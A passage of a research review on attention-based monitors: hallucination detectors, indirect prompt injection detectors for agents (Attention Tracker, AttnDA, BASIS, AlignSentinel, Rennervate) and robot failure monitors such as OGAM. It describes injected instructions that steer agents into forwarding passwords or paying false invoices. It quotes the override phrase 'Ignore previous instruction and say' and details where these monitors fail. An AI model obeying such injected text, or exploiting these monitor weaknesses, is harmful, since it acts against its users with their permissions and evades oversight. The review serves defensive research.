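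The best recent attention detectors do not measure attention to the source. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on the largest amounts of attention received by individual tokens in each head. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, its AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.896, and it beat six other attention methods in 23 of them, often by about 0.01. It relied most on sinks (tokens that receive a large share of attention) with unusually long value vectors, which do affect a head's output. A monitor that tracks objects should leave sinks out, but they can evidently be useful as a separate signal. Binkowski and colleagues did not compare their detector with hidden-state probes or sampling, and they describe the signal as correlational.

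High scores on one benchmark may also come from superficial features of the answers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that attention entropy scored 0.87 to 0.94 on the HaluEval-QA question set, while self-consistency was at chance. Hidden-state probes scored at least 0.997. The entropy came from the model's first block, which has hardly processed the text, so it may largely reflect the length or wording of the answers.

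All these detectors depend on the model they were trained on. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on five language models and tested them on a sixth. Lookback ratios and hidden-state probes both fell to an AUROC of about 0.51. For one hallucinated token, the lookback ratios of heads in the same positions in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had a correlation of only 0.04. LEMON, which ignores the order of the heads, reached 0.69, or 0.66 without the token probabilities it also uses. That is an improvement, but not enough to install a detector on a new model without fresh labelled data.

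### Ignoring the source and misreading it

Attention is most useful as a signal when other material draws the model away from the evidence. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested this in 126,473 trials with small language models. The share of their attention on the evidence fell from 0.51–0.77 in a short text to 0.17–0.31 when the text contained competing material. A measure based on this share explained 35 to 58% of the variation in the models' loss (a measure of prediction error), whereas text length explained 2 to 8%. Without competing material, attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variation. One model withstood losing about half of its usual attention on the evidence and then failed abruptly, which would provide a natural threshold for an alarm.

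Attention is a poor guide to whether a model is right when the model finds the evidence but misreads it. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), models had to say whether a letter matched the one two, three or four places earlier. When they missed a match, the heads that normally find the earlier letter had attended elsewhere in only 16%, 7% and 8% of cases, respectively. In 41 to 57% of misses, those heads attended to the correct letter, but their outputs already pointed to the wrong answer. In another 27 to 43%, the outputs pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it. An alarm for stray attention would have missed most of these errors. It would also have gone off in about three quarters of the cases where the letters differed and the model correctly reported no match.

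Models differ in how often they misread their evidence. *VELD-QA* (2026) gave models every page they needed from long documents, along with extra pages. In 87% of the resulting errors by two Gemini 2.5 models, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 2 to 4 points from the extra pages. Attention to the source also can't show that the source is wrong, for example when glare hides an object from the camera.

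A monitor can catch some of the remaining errors by testing whether the answer depends on the region the model attends to. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses attention to choose a region, masks it and measures how far the probability of the model's word falls. A small fall suggests that the model is relying on language patterns instead of the image. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) gives this approach some support. When LLaVA-NeXT could read the target if guided to it but still answered wrongly, blocking attention to the target changed the answer less often than it did in a version of the image that caused no error. However, each check requires another run of the model, and a model that depends on the right region but misreads it would still pass.

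## Can attention show that an injected instruction is steering an agent?

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something an agent fetches, such as an email or a tool's output, to draw the model away from its task. The agent may then carry out that instruction with the user's permissions, for example by forwarding a password or paying a false invoice.

A monitor has to decide whether to block an agent after the agent has read the fetched text but before it acts on it. A needless block leaves the user's task unfinished, while a missed attack may lose money that can't be recovered. Attention weights are available in time for this decision because a language model processes its whole prompt before it writes the first word of a reply, so the monitor can use the weights from the prompt's last token.

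### How Attention Tracker decides

Hung and colleagues call the shift of attention from the user's instruction to an injected one the distraction effect. Their detector, Attention Tracker, measures it in each head with the focus score from the published code,

A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

where A(I) and A(D) are the weights that the last token of the prompt gives to the instruction and the data.

The developer first has to find the heads that show the effect, which takes 60 short prompts. GPT-4 writes 30 random sentences to serve as harmless data, and the instruction is to say a random word. The attack versions add "Ignore previous instruction and say" and another word to the same sentences. For each head, the developer calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the focus score on both sets, and keeps the head if

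(μ_normal − 4σ_normal) − (μ_attack + 4σ_attack) > 0

The two sets of scores must therefore stay apart even after each mean moves four standard deviations towards the other. With invented scores for three heads, the rule works like this:

| Head | Normal prompts (μ, σ) | Attacks (μ, σ) | Remaining gap | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.03 | 0.30, 0.04 | 0.58 − 0.46 = 0.12 | Yes |
| B | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.40, 0.05 | 0.48 − 0.60 = −0.12 | No |
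| C | 0.60, 0.02 | 0.35, 0.03 | 0.52 − 0.47 = 0.05 | Yes |

Head B's means are as far apart as head A's, but its scores vary too much from prompt to prompt.

When the agent fetches an email, the monitor averages the focus scores of heads A and C. Suppose head A puts 0.24 of its weight on the instruction and 0.36 on the email, for a score of 0.40, and head C puts 0.10 and 0.30, for a score of 0.25. The average is 0.325, so with a threshold of 0.5 the monitor blocks the email. A harmless email might give scores of 0.75 and 0.55, which average 0.65, so the monitor would let it through.

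The rule keeps about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B, or roughly three. On deepset, a public collection of short prompts with and without injections, those heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for an average over all heads and 0.869 for a stricter rule that left about one head.

Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker had an AUROC of at least 0.97 on deepset and 0.99 on another set of short prompts. Hung and colleagues reported that the same heads showed the effect on different datasets and longer data barely lowered the focus score. If both findings held for agents, a developer could choose the heads once and use the detector anywhere.

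### From short prompts to an agent's tools

Kawasaki and Lee tested this on the same five models. Kawasaki works for HiddenLayer, an AI security company that sponsored the study, and Lee is at Oregon State University. They chose the heads from the synthetic sentences, as before, and got an average AUROC of 0.97 on deepset. They then ran the detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents carry out tasks such as banking and the attacks are inside the structured results that tools return. They treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool result as the data, and the average AUROC fell to 0.57.

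Results varied between models, from 0.83 for Gemma 2 down to 0.39 for Qwen2. A score below 0.5 means that Qwen2's selected heads usually put more attention on the user's task when an attack was present, the opposite of the pattern the alarm relies on. Average scores were higher on two other agent benchmarks, at 0.72 on InjecAgent, which covers 17 tools, and 0.89 on LLMail-Inject, a set of attacks on a simulated email assistant.

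Kawasaki and Lee attribute the failure to the length and structure of the tool results, which are far longer than the deepset prompts. That is plausible, but they did not vary length on its own, and AgentDojo differs from deepset in many other ways.

They also built a replacement, AttnDA, which uses every head instead of a chosen few. It gives each head the weight

w = (μ_attack − μ_normal) / (σ²_attack + σ²_normal)

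and adds up the weighted focus scores. (The full formula has a small extra term that keeps the weights stable.) In the invented example, head B would count a little over a quarter as much as head A, whereas Attention Tracker ignores it. A head whose focus on the instruction rises during attacks gets a positive weight. Attention Tracker's rule discards all such heads.

These are the average AUROCs on AgentDojo for the two detectors after training on different data:

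| Training data | Attention Tracker | AttnDA |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| deepset | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| InjecAgent | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The attention weights evidently contain information about attacks on AgentDojo, but a detector has to be trained on AgentDojo to use it. Training on other data didn't help much.

To find out why, Kawasaki and Lee compared the head weights that AttnDA learned for Qwen2 on each dataset. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The AgentDojo weights had a similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with the others. Weights fitted to two random resamples of AgentDojo had a similarity of 0.80, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference. On AgentDojo, 42% of the heads focused more on the user's task during attacks. Those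 heads carried 27% of the total squared weight, compared with under 4% on every other dataset.

Different weights don't always prevent transfer, though. AttnDA trained on AgentDojo reached 0.81 to 0.86 on the other three benchmarks, about the same as detectors trained on other data. Nearly all heads lose focus together on those benchmarks, so many weightings probably work, while detection on AgentDojo seems to require a particular one.

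The study's main weakness is its small size. Limited GPU memory restricted it to 51 AgentDojo samples, 25 from banking and 26 from Slack, which supplied both the training and the test data. The 95% interval for AttnDA's 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00 and covers only the uncertainty from the test samples. About a quarter of the heads did not reliably keep the same sign when the training data were resampled. AttnDA's lead over Attention Tracker on AgentDojo is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty, but the 0.94 figure is too uncertain to base a safety requirement on.

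More complicated classifiers transferred worse. For Qwen2, a version of AttnDA that also modelled how heads in the same layer vary together scored 0.98 on AgentDojo but 0.31 on LLMail-Inject and 0.26 on InjecAgent. A developer who chose a detector by its AgentDojo score alone would pick the one that transferred worst.

Attention transferred better than hidden states here. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, a linear probe on the last layer's hidden states averaged 0.58, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA. Hidden-state probes easily beat attention in the tests on questions about images, but those tests did not evaluate the probes on a new kind of data, and the probes could use the best layer.

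### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

An agent can read an injected instruction and ignore it. Kawasaki and Lee counted every injected text as an attack, whether or not the model obeyed it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) separates the injections the model obeyed from those it ignored. Gupta and Tembey both work for Operant AI, another security vendor.

The experiments used two models from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and 2,000 attacks on each. A language model judged every response twice, and responses got a further review if the judgments disagreed or were uncertain. An attack counted as successful only if the response did what the attacker asked, so a response that only quoted the injection or warned about it did not count. Attacks succeeded 800 times against Qwen and 569 times against Gemma.

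Gupta and Tembey compared Attention Tracker with four other internal signals. PIShield is a probe trained to separate injected prompts from clean ones using the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The exposure probe is similar, but it is trained on agent records to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The role probe measures how closely the model's representation of the fetched text resembles that of a system message, which normally has the most authority. The Jacobian lens translates hidden states into words the model might be about to use, and a classifier then checks for words such as "injection" and "fraud".

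The AUROCs below compare successful and failed attacks separately with the same 1,000 harmless prompts:

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
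| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five at detecting successful attacks on both models, although it chose its heads (19 in Qwen, 12 in Gemma) using the same simple synthetic sentences as before. PIShield was the best at detecting failed attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for a model to recognise and therefore to refuse. But to obey an injection, a model has to use the injected text when it forms its reply, and attention from the last token is close to that step.

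This pattern has advantages for deciding whether to block. If an attack is failing, the agent is still doing the user's task, and a block only interrupts it. On Qwen, PIShield gave failed attacks an average score of 0.86 and successful ones 0.59, so a strict threshold would block many failing attacks and miss many successful ones. PIShield would still be useful for recording who is attempting attacks, which an operator will want to know even when the attacks fail.

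The split also shows how much the overall AUROC depends on the share of attacks that succeed. On Qwen, 40% succeeded, and Attention Tracker's overall AUROC was 0.4 × 0.949 + 0.6 × 0.691 = 0.794. If only 10% had succeeded, it would have been 0.717. A detector like this can therefore appear to get worse just because the model has become better at refusing.

### Why the prompt template matters

Every prompt in this comparison, whether harmless or an attack, had the same system message and the same two labelled fields, one for the task and one for the external content. This makes the comparison fair because attention responds to formatting. If the attacks had used a different layout, a detector could have scored well by recognising that layout.

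But the template also gives Attention Tracker nearly ideal conditions, with one instruction, one block of data and an exactly known boundary between them. A working agent may have a long history that includes several requests, earlier tool calls and its own notes. Someone has to decide which tokens count as instruction, and it is easy to get this wrong. Kawasaki and Lee found that the original Attention Tracker code misplaced the boundaries for some models.

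A developer who controls how an agent's prompts are built can use a fixed template, and probably should if the detector depends on one. The detector's test results then apply only to that template, so the developer would need to test it again if the format of a tool's output changes.

The attacks themselves are another reason for caution. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that succeeded, all of which added text telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request. These versions make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so part of Gemma's result may reflect attention to the added text. On Qwen they were only 53 of 800, too few to explain much of its result, which was the stronger of the two.

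The models also only wrote replies, many of them document summaries, and used no tools. Because the study set no thresholds, an AUROC of 0.949 does not show how many harmless prompts a monitor would block to catch, say, 95% of successful attacks.

### Do the two studies disagree?

Part of the gap between the same detector's AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.949 could come from how often the attacks succeeded. If the models in AgentDojo ignored most of the injections, a detector that mainly responds to successful attacks would do badly there.

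This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even on failed attacks, Gupta and Tembey measured 0.64 to 0.69, above the AgentDojo average and far above the 0.39 for Qwen2. AttnDA also reached 0.94 on AgentDojo without information about which attacks had worked. Attention did contain a signal, but Attention Tracker missed it because it used the wrong heads and assumed that focus always falls.

Both results are probably right for their own conditions. When a single task is clearly separated from a single block of text, the attention heads that shift in simple synthetic attacks also shift in realistic ones, especially when the model obeys. In long, structured tool results, other heads matter, and many of them shift in the opposite direction. The models in the AgentDojo test were also older and much smaller. Splitting the AgentDojo attacks by outcome would show how much each factor contributes,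 but neither study did this.

Both papers have authors who work for companies that sell protection for AI systems, and Kawasaki and Lee were also promoting their own detector. A replication by people with no product in this market would be valuable, particularly for the AgentDojo result.

### Training a detector on obedience

A detector meant to block only the attacks that would work can learn to identify them directly. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first measured how many blocks are unnecessary. They attacked Qwen3-8B 500 times while it classified film reviews as positive or negative. With the plainest prompt, 322 of the attacks failed without any defence. When the prompt repeated the task after the review, all 500 failed. Attention Tracker would have blocked all of these failed attacks because it recognised them as injections.

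BASIS computes the same ratio of attention on instruction and data for every head, and trains two linear classifiers on these ratios. The first, called the existence probe, is trained to distinguish injected prompts from clean ones. The second, the breach probe, is trained only on injected prompts and predicts whether the model followed the injected instruction. The system rejects an input only when both scores exceed their thresholds.

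Across six models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the existence probe separated clean and injected prompts perfectly. But it was poor at predicting whether an attack would work, with an AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe. The two probes also relied on different heads. On Qwen3-8B, the existence probe typically used about 10 heads, most of which lost focus on the instruction during attacks. The breach probe used 100 to 300, with roughly equal numbers gaining and losing focus. This resembles the mixture that Kawasaki and Lee found on AgentDojo, and it suggests that a few heads chosen for one simple shift are not enough to predict what a model will do.

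On the film reviews, BASIS reduced the rejection of failed attacks from 100% to between 0 and 12%, depending on the prompt template. At most 3.8% of all attacks got through and worked. BASIS did much worse on translation with Qwen3-32B, where it still rejected 22 to 38% of failed attacks, and 6 to 19% of all attacks got through and worked. Attention Tracker let none through because it blocked everything. For an agent that can make payments, a developer might reasonably prefer needless blocks to successful attacks.

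The test conditions were also far from those of an agent. Each prompt was a single request, and every attack told the model to output only a fixed phrase, such as "Task hijacked successfully". The training and test attacks came from the same templates. Even a probe trained on one type of attack detected all the other types perfectly, so the attacks were probably too easy to spot.

The result from Qin and colleagues complicates the idea that a shift of attention is a sign of obedience. They found that Attention Tracker could perfectly tell failed attacks from harmless prompts, while Gupta and Tembey found that it could hardly do so. Blunt commands at the end of a short text, like those Qin and colleagues used, may well attract the selected heads even when the model ignores them. Gupta and Tembey's varied injections, many of them buried in support tickets or code, may attract those heads mainly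 when they work. Whether Attention Tracker detects the presence of an injection or the model's obedience to it thus seems to depend on the attacks, and a developer has to check which it detects.

### Instructions that belong in the data

Some instructions in fetched text are legitimate. An agent that helps a user revise an essay might call a grammar tool that returns advice to simplify long sentences. A detector that treats every instruction in a tool's output as an attack would block this advice.

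Jia, Wang and colleagues at Duke University and NVIDIA (2026) therefore trained *AlignSentinel*, a detector with three classes: instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that support it, and text without instructions. AlignSentinel reads the attention from every token of the tool's output to every token of the user's request, in all heads. The simpler version averages the attention over all these token pairs and passes the result to a small neural network. The better version runs the network on each pair before averaging, so a few unusual pairs are less likely to be averaged out.

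No existing benchmark covered all three classes well, so Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write one, with ten agents in each of eight areas, such as shopping and coding. The researchers trained on eight agents per area and tested on the other two. For injections in tool outputs with Qwen3-8B, AlignSentinel's false-alarm and miss rates were at most 1% in every area. Attention Tracker missed 1 to 49% of these attacks, depending on the area, and raised false alarms on 1 to 15% of harmless outputs. For injections in the user's own message, Attention Tracker missed 49 to 95%. Its false-alarm rate was never above 2% in that setting, so a looser threshold might have caught more.

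AlignSentinel's exact error rates are uncertain. The simpler version's reported averages across the eight areas are 2% false alarms and 4% misses, which is higher than any of the eight individual figures. The same language model also wrote the training and test material, so the detector may have benefited from habits of style that real attackers don't share.

The detector transferred fairly well to other data. When Jia and colleagues trained the simpler version on four areas and tested it on tool outputs from the other four, the false alarm rate was at most 8% and the miss rate at most 4%. On IHEval, another group's benchmark, it made almost no errors on tool outputs but missed 10 to 16% of the conflicting instructions in user messages. On an older set of short prompts, which two of AlignSentinel's developers had helped create, it raised false alarms on 15% of harmless inputs with Llama 3.1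 and 3% with Qwen3. Jia and colleagues did not test it on AgentDojo, the benchmark where Attention Tracker failed, and Qin and colleagues did not test BASIS there, so it is unknown whether either detector would work on that benchmark. Their main results also assume an attacker who does not adapt to the detector.

### Removing the injection instead of blocking

Rennervate, a defence introduced in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025), tries to cut only the injected words out of a fetched text instead of rejecting all of it. A trained classifier estimates whether each token of the text belongs to an injection, based on how much attention the tokens of the model's response give that token. Rennervate smooths these estimates over neighbouring tokens and reports an attack if it finds a long enough run of suspicious tokens.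 It can then delete the suspicious tokens so that the agent can continue with the rest of the text.

Zhong and colleagues report that Rennervate beat 15 other defences at both detecting and removing injections, across five models and six datasets. But it needs tokens from the response, so the model has to start writing before the check is complete. An agent that uses it must hold back every tool call until the check is done, and reading the attention weights takes extra memory.

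With deletion, the user may also not notice a mistake. If Rennervate removes a genuine line from an invoice, the agent will carry on with the remaining text and may pay the wrong amount. If the task were blocked instead, the user would at least know that something went wrong. A system that deletes text should therefore show the user what it removed before the agent makes a payment.

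## Can attention tell that a robot is failing?

A robot queries its model many times during the several seconds it takes to carry out an instruction, so a monitor can track attention throughout the movement and stop the robot partway. A monitor for prompt injection, by contrast, makes one decision about each text an agent fetches.

The most fully developed monitor of this kind is Object-Grounded Attention Monitoring, or OGAM, which Darwish and colleagues published in October 2026.

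### From attention maps to four numbers

Each time the robot's model chooses its next actions, OGAM computes gradient-weighted attention over the camera image and adds up the share that falls on each object. These shares are hard to compare between tasks, because one instruction names a bowl and another names a wine bottle. OGAM therefore groups the objects by their role in the instruction and keeps four numbers. For "put the bowl on the plate", they might look like this:

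| Role | Attention share | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Named objects (bowl 0.25, plate 0.11) | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Strongest competitor (stove) | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| All other objects | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Gripper | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The remaining 0.30 falls on the background. OGAM uses the square roots of the shares so that one large share doesn't dominate the rest, and records the four numbers every 0.2 seconds.

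It then compares this sequence with one from a successful run. Comparing the two at equal times would penalise a robot that does everything right but slowly. Dynamic time warping avoids this by matching one moment in one run with several consecutive moments in the other, without changing their order. It finds the cheapest match with

D(i, j) = c(i, j) + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1)

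where c(i, j) is the total difference between the four numbers at moment i of the current run and moment j of the successful one, and D(i, j) is the cost of the best match up to those two moments.

Suppose there were only one number at each moment, and it went 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 in the successful run and 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 in the current one. Comparing the first three moments directly gives a total difference of 0.7, while time warping matches the two full runs with a total difference of 0.

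OGAM calculates two costs from these matches, each adjusted for the length of the match. The on-track cost compares the run so far with the best-fitting opening stretch of the successful run, and rises when attention takes a different course. The completion cost compares the run so far with the entire successful run, and falls towards zero once attention has gone through the whole sequence. OGAM needs both because time warping allows waiting, so a robot that freezes at the start stays on track indefinitely but never completes the sequence.

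### How OGAM decides to stop

Some tasks have higher costs than others even when they go well, so OGAM subtracts the average cost of successful runs of the same task at the same moment. It stops the robot if the excess in either cost stays above

q × (standard deviation of the excess in successful runs)

for three seconds. It ignores the first two seconds, while attention settles, so the earliest possible stop comes at five seconds.

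The number q sets how much deviation OGAM tolerates. Darwish and colleagues chose it by conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from the ranking of past scores. For each successful run, they calculated the smallest q that would have let it finish. They sorted these values and took the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of successful runs. The robot model π0.5 had 119 successes, so they took the 114th value, which was 2.04, and five successes had higher values.

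The rates of false stops are low, 3 to 5% across four models, largely because the calibration aims for 5%. They are still somewhat informative, because Darwish and colleagues tested each successful run against a threshold fitted to the other successful runs. But all the runs came from the same ten tasks, so the rates are little evidence of how the method would do on other tasks. Darwish and colleagues do not claim a guaranteed limit of 5%, because they used the same runs to calculate the averages, the spread and the threshold. When they set aside separate runs for the threshold, average detection on OpenVLA-OFT fell from 87% to 76%.

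### What OGAM caught

The tests used ten simulated kitchen tasks from LIBERO-Goal, a standard benchmark, with 13 rewordings of each instruction. All four models completed every task with the original wording. With the rewordings, success rates ranged from 48% for OpenVLA to 92% for π0.5.

OGAM stopped 87 to 100% of the failed runs. The median stop came after 5.0 to 11.5 seconds, depending on the model, in runs limited to 20 seconds. Darwish and colleagues also put other signals through the same stop rule and calibration. These are the percentages of failures that each one caught:

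| Signal | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAM | 87 | 87 | 96 | 100 |
| Sequence of actions, time-warped | 72 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on failures | 73 | 100 | 80 | 82 |
| Attention share of the named objects | 51 | 53 | 40 | 82 |
| Model's uncertainty | 15 | not available | 60 | 91 |

The plain share of attention on the named objects did badly, so most of OGAM's strength comes from the other roles and from the comparison over time. Without time warping, OGAM caught only 60% of failures on UniVLA.

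The most serious alternative to OGAM is monitoring the robot's sequence of actions, because this requires no attention weights, gradients or object outlines. On OpenVLA, OGAM detected 58 of 67 failures, while monitoring the actions detected 48. On each of the other three models, the two methods' counts differed by at most one. So almost all the evidence that attention helps detect failures better than actions alone comes from one model.

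Most of the failures that OGAM missed were failed grasps in which attention was on the right object. Some of the false stops occurred because attention moved from the gripper to the target a second earlier than in the successful run.

All the tests were in simulation, and the simulator supplied exact outlines of the objects. When image-segmentation models supplied the object outlines instead, detection fell by at most five percentage points, but the gripper's outline still came from the simulator. When the segmentation model had to track the gripper too, detection fell to 76% on OpenVLA and 84% on UniVLA. Darwish and colleagues also worked out from recordings when OGAM would have stopped each run, so it never interrupted a robot.

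OGAM also needs a successful run to compare against. Darwish and colleagues recombined the actions and objects in one scene into 87 new instructions, 24 of which were feasible, and none of the four models completed any of them. A monitor is most useful on unfamiliar requests like these, but OGAM would have had no successful run to use. Attention still carried some information on these requests. In the 23 OpenVLA runs where the robot went to the most relevant named object, that object's median early share of attention was 0.26, compared with 0.06 in the other runs (AUROC 0.79).

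### Would a timer do as well?

The recordings ended as soon as the robot succeeded, while failed runs continued to the 20-second limit, so a run's length indicates its outcome. A timer could stop any run still going when 95% of successful runs have finished. If that point comes before 20 seconds, the timer would stop only 5% of the successes and every failure, a better detection rate than OGAM's. Darwish and colleagues compared OGAM with six other signals, but not with a timer.

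*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in several other failure detectors for robots by replacing each detector's score with the number of steps elapsed and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. On PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the step count reached a balanced accuracy of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER, a published detector that uses camera images and planned actions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged.

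They confirmed the cause with 816 new simulated episodes. When all episodes ran for the same length of time, the timer scored 0.500, which is chance. When the episodes stopped at success, it scored 0.965.

The best score that any timer can reach depends only on the lengths of the runs:

½ × (1 + D)

D is the largest gap at any moment between the share of successes that have finished and the share of failures that have finished. If 95% of successes and no failures have finished by 12 seconds, the limit is ½ × (1 + 0.95), or 0.975. Anyone who publishes a failure detector can calculate this limit before running the detector.

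The same thing happens on tasks closely related to OGAM's. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial with a distracting object added. The number of times the model had planned new actions was enough on its own to separate failures from successes, with an AUROC of 0.999.

Some evidence suggests that OGAM is more than a timer. The other signals in its comparison had the same advantage from run length, yet several caught far fewer failures, so that advantage alone does not ensure high detection. On π0.5, the median stop came at 5.0 seconds, the earliest OGAM allows. A timer could match that only if nearly all successful runs finished within five seconds. On UniVLA, the median was 11.5 seconds, and a timer might well be as fast. The completion cost probably also behaves somewhat like a timer, since it stands out most after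 other runs would normally have finished.

A time limit is a sensible safeguard for a robot, but a timer detects failure only once the task is overdue, which may be long after the damage is done. When Li, Fan and colleagues used a score that rewards early alarms, the timer was never significantly better than FIPER on any of five tasks. They also ran a test that compared only runs still in progress at the same moment, on which a timer does no better than chance. FIPER scored 0.533 on this test a quarter of the way through PushT, so most of its apparent skill on that task had disappeared.

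Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that 64 to 66% of the frames in OpenVLA's failed simulated runs came after things had gone wrong. On a real robot, where an operator stopped failing attempts early, only 9 to 14% did. Their monitor, which reads a model's internal features, had a median AUROC of 0.86 to 1.00 on simulated samples as small as the robot's, but only 0.70 and 0.60 on the robot. They attribute the difference to how much of each failure was recorded. OGAM's results could be weaker on hardware for the same reason.

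### Three heads that follow a route

A robot navigating a building can fail by leaving its route. In March 2026, Jeong and colleagues studied NaVILA, a navigation model that receives a series of camera frames and a written description of the route. They looked for attention heads that link early frames to the first words of the description and later frames to later words. Among these, they picked the heads whose focus differed most between steps on the route and steps off it. A combination of three heads out of 1,024 worked best.

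The detector averages the entropy of these heads and calculates

R = entropy now / average entropy over the previous ten steps

The attention detector raises an alarm when R stays above 0.95 for nine steps in a row. On simulated routes, it detected 44.6% of the episodes that went off course in familiar buildings and 41.9% in new ones, with false alarms in 11.7% and 9.6% of the normal episodes. A simple check for whether the robot had stopped moving detected 24.5% and 29.6%, with false alarms in 4.8% and 5.9%. On a second set of routes with more complex descriptions, the attention detector detected 36.1% and 32.7%.

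Jeong and colleagues' rule detects nine steps without a clear sharpening of attention, although they describe a high R as a sudden scattering of attention. The threshold is 0.95, and R is exactly 1 when the entropy does not change, so nine steps of unchanged entropy are enough to set off the alarm. Even if the entropy fell by 0.9% at each step, R would still be just above 0.95 and the alarm would go off.

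This could still be a useful sign, because a robot that follows its route may keep refocusing as it moves on to new words, while a lost robot may not. But it differs from the signal Jeong and colleagues describe, and it is easier to confuse with elapsed time, because a longer episode has more chances to include nine such steps. They compared their signal with two checks on the robot's movement but not with a timer.

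The results for individual steps are especially hard to interpret. Once a robot leaves the route, the labels mark every remaining step as off-route, so a late alarm will usually count as correct. In the training episodes that went off course partway, 65% of steps were labeled off-route. Marking every step as off-route would have given an F1 of 0.79, while the detector scored 0.74. The results for whole episodes are better evidence because they include normal episodes, in which the detector could raise a false alarm.

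The detector adds only about 20 milliseconds to a step that takes 584, but it is slow to react. On the physical robot in Jeong and colleagues' demonstration, the navigation model runs about once every three seconds, so nine steps take roughly half a minute. That delay may be acceptable when a robot is lost, but it is too long when the robot is about to hit someone.

### Attention before the first grasp

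The strongest evidence that attention can predict a robot's failure early comes from Park and colleagues, who found an AUROC of 0.93 for attention on the target in 80 simulated episodes. Early here means before the robot had picked up its first object and before a third of the episode had passed.

The AUROC depended heavily on timing and even more on which object was measured. With each share of attention divided by the object's area in the image, the AUROC was 0.89 in the early period but 0.70 over the whole episode. The same measure for the destination, where the robot would later put the object down, had an early-period AUROC of 0.55, close to chance.

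This comparison also makes elapsed time an unlikely explanation. The early period could differ in length between successes and failures, but its length was the same for both objects, and only attention on the target predicted the outcome. Park and colleagues chose the head using four episodes from a different group of tasks, so they did not pick it for its ability to predict success.

Some of the 0.93 may reflect which task the robot was doing, though, because Park and colleagues' episodes came from several tasks. This would happen if the head attends less to the target in harder tasks. In another collection of LIBERO runs, Li, Fan and colleagues predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.843 from the identity of the task alone. Separate results for each task would show how large the effect is, although 80 episodes would leave only a few for each task.

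The result seems to contradict the tests on questions about images, in which Mann and colleagues found that attention entropy predicted correct answers no better than guessing. Differences in what the two groups measured could explain this. Mann and colleagues averaged attention over all heads, whereas Park and colleagues read one head that tracks the target. Park and colleagues also measured attention on a particular object, which predicted success better than the entropy of the same head did.

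The third difference is the outcome. A robot that reaches for the wrong object will fail however well it moves, and its attention can reveal the mistake before the robot gets there. A model that answers questions often finds the right object and then misreads it, so its attention looks normal. OGAM misses failed grasps for the same reason. No experiment has varied the head, the measure and the outcome one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

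To use this signal in a working robot, a monitor would have to work out from the instruction which object is the right one at each stage of the task. Park and colleagues got this information from the simulator. If the monitor picked the wrong object, it would rate attention to the right one as a fault.

### Detectors that read something else

Other signals take just as little compute as attention, and some are backed by more evidence from real robots. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two of them. One measures how far the model's last hidden states lie from those it produced on its training data, relative to their usual variation. The other measures how much consecutive plans disagree where they overlap. If a model plans ten movements, carries out five and then plans again, the last five movements of the old plan should resemble the first five of the new one.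 VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either signal exceeds its threshold, and it needs no examples of failure.

Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real-world tasks with two robot models, X-VLA and π0.5, using about 80 runs for each combination of task and model. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector catches most failures and few of its alarms are false (1 is perfect). VLA-FAIL scored 0.86 to 1.00 on X-VLA and 0.63 to 0.96 on π0.5, and it added at most 3 milliseconds to each round of planning.

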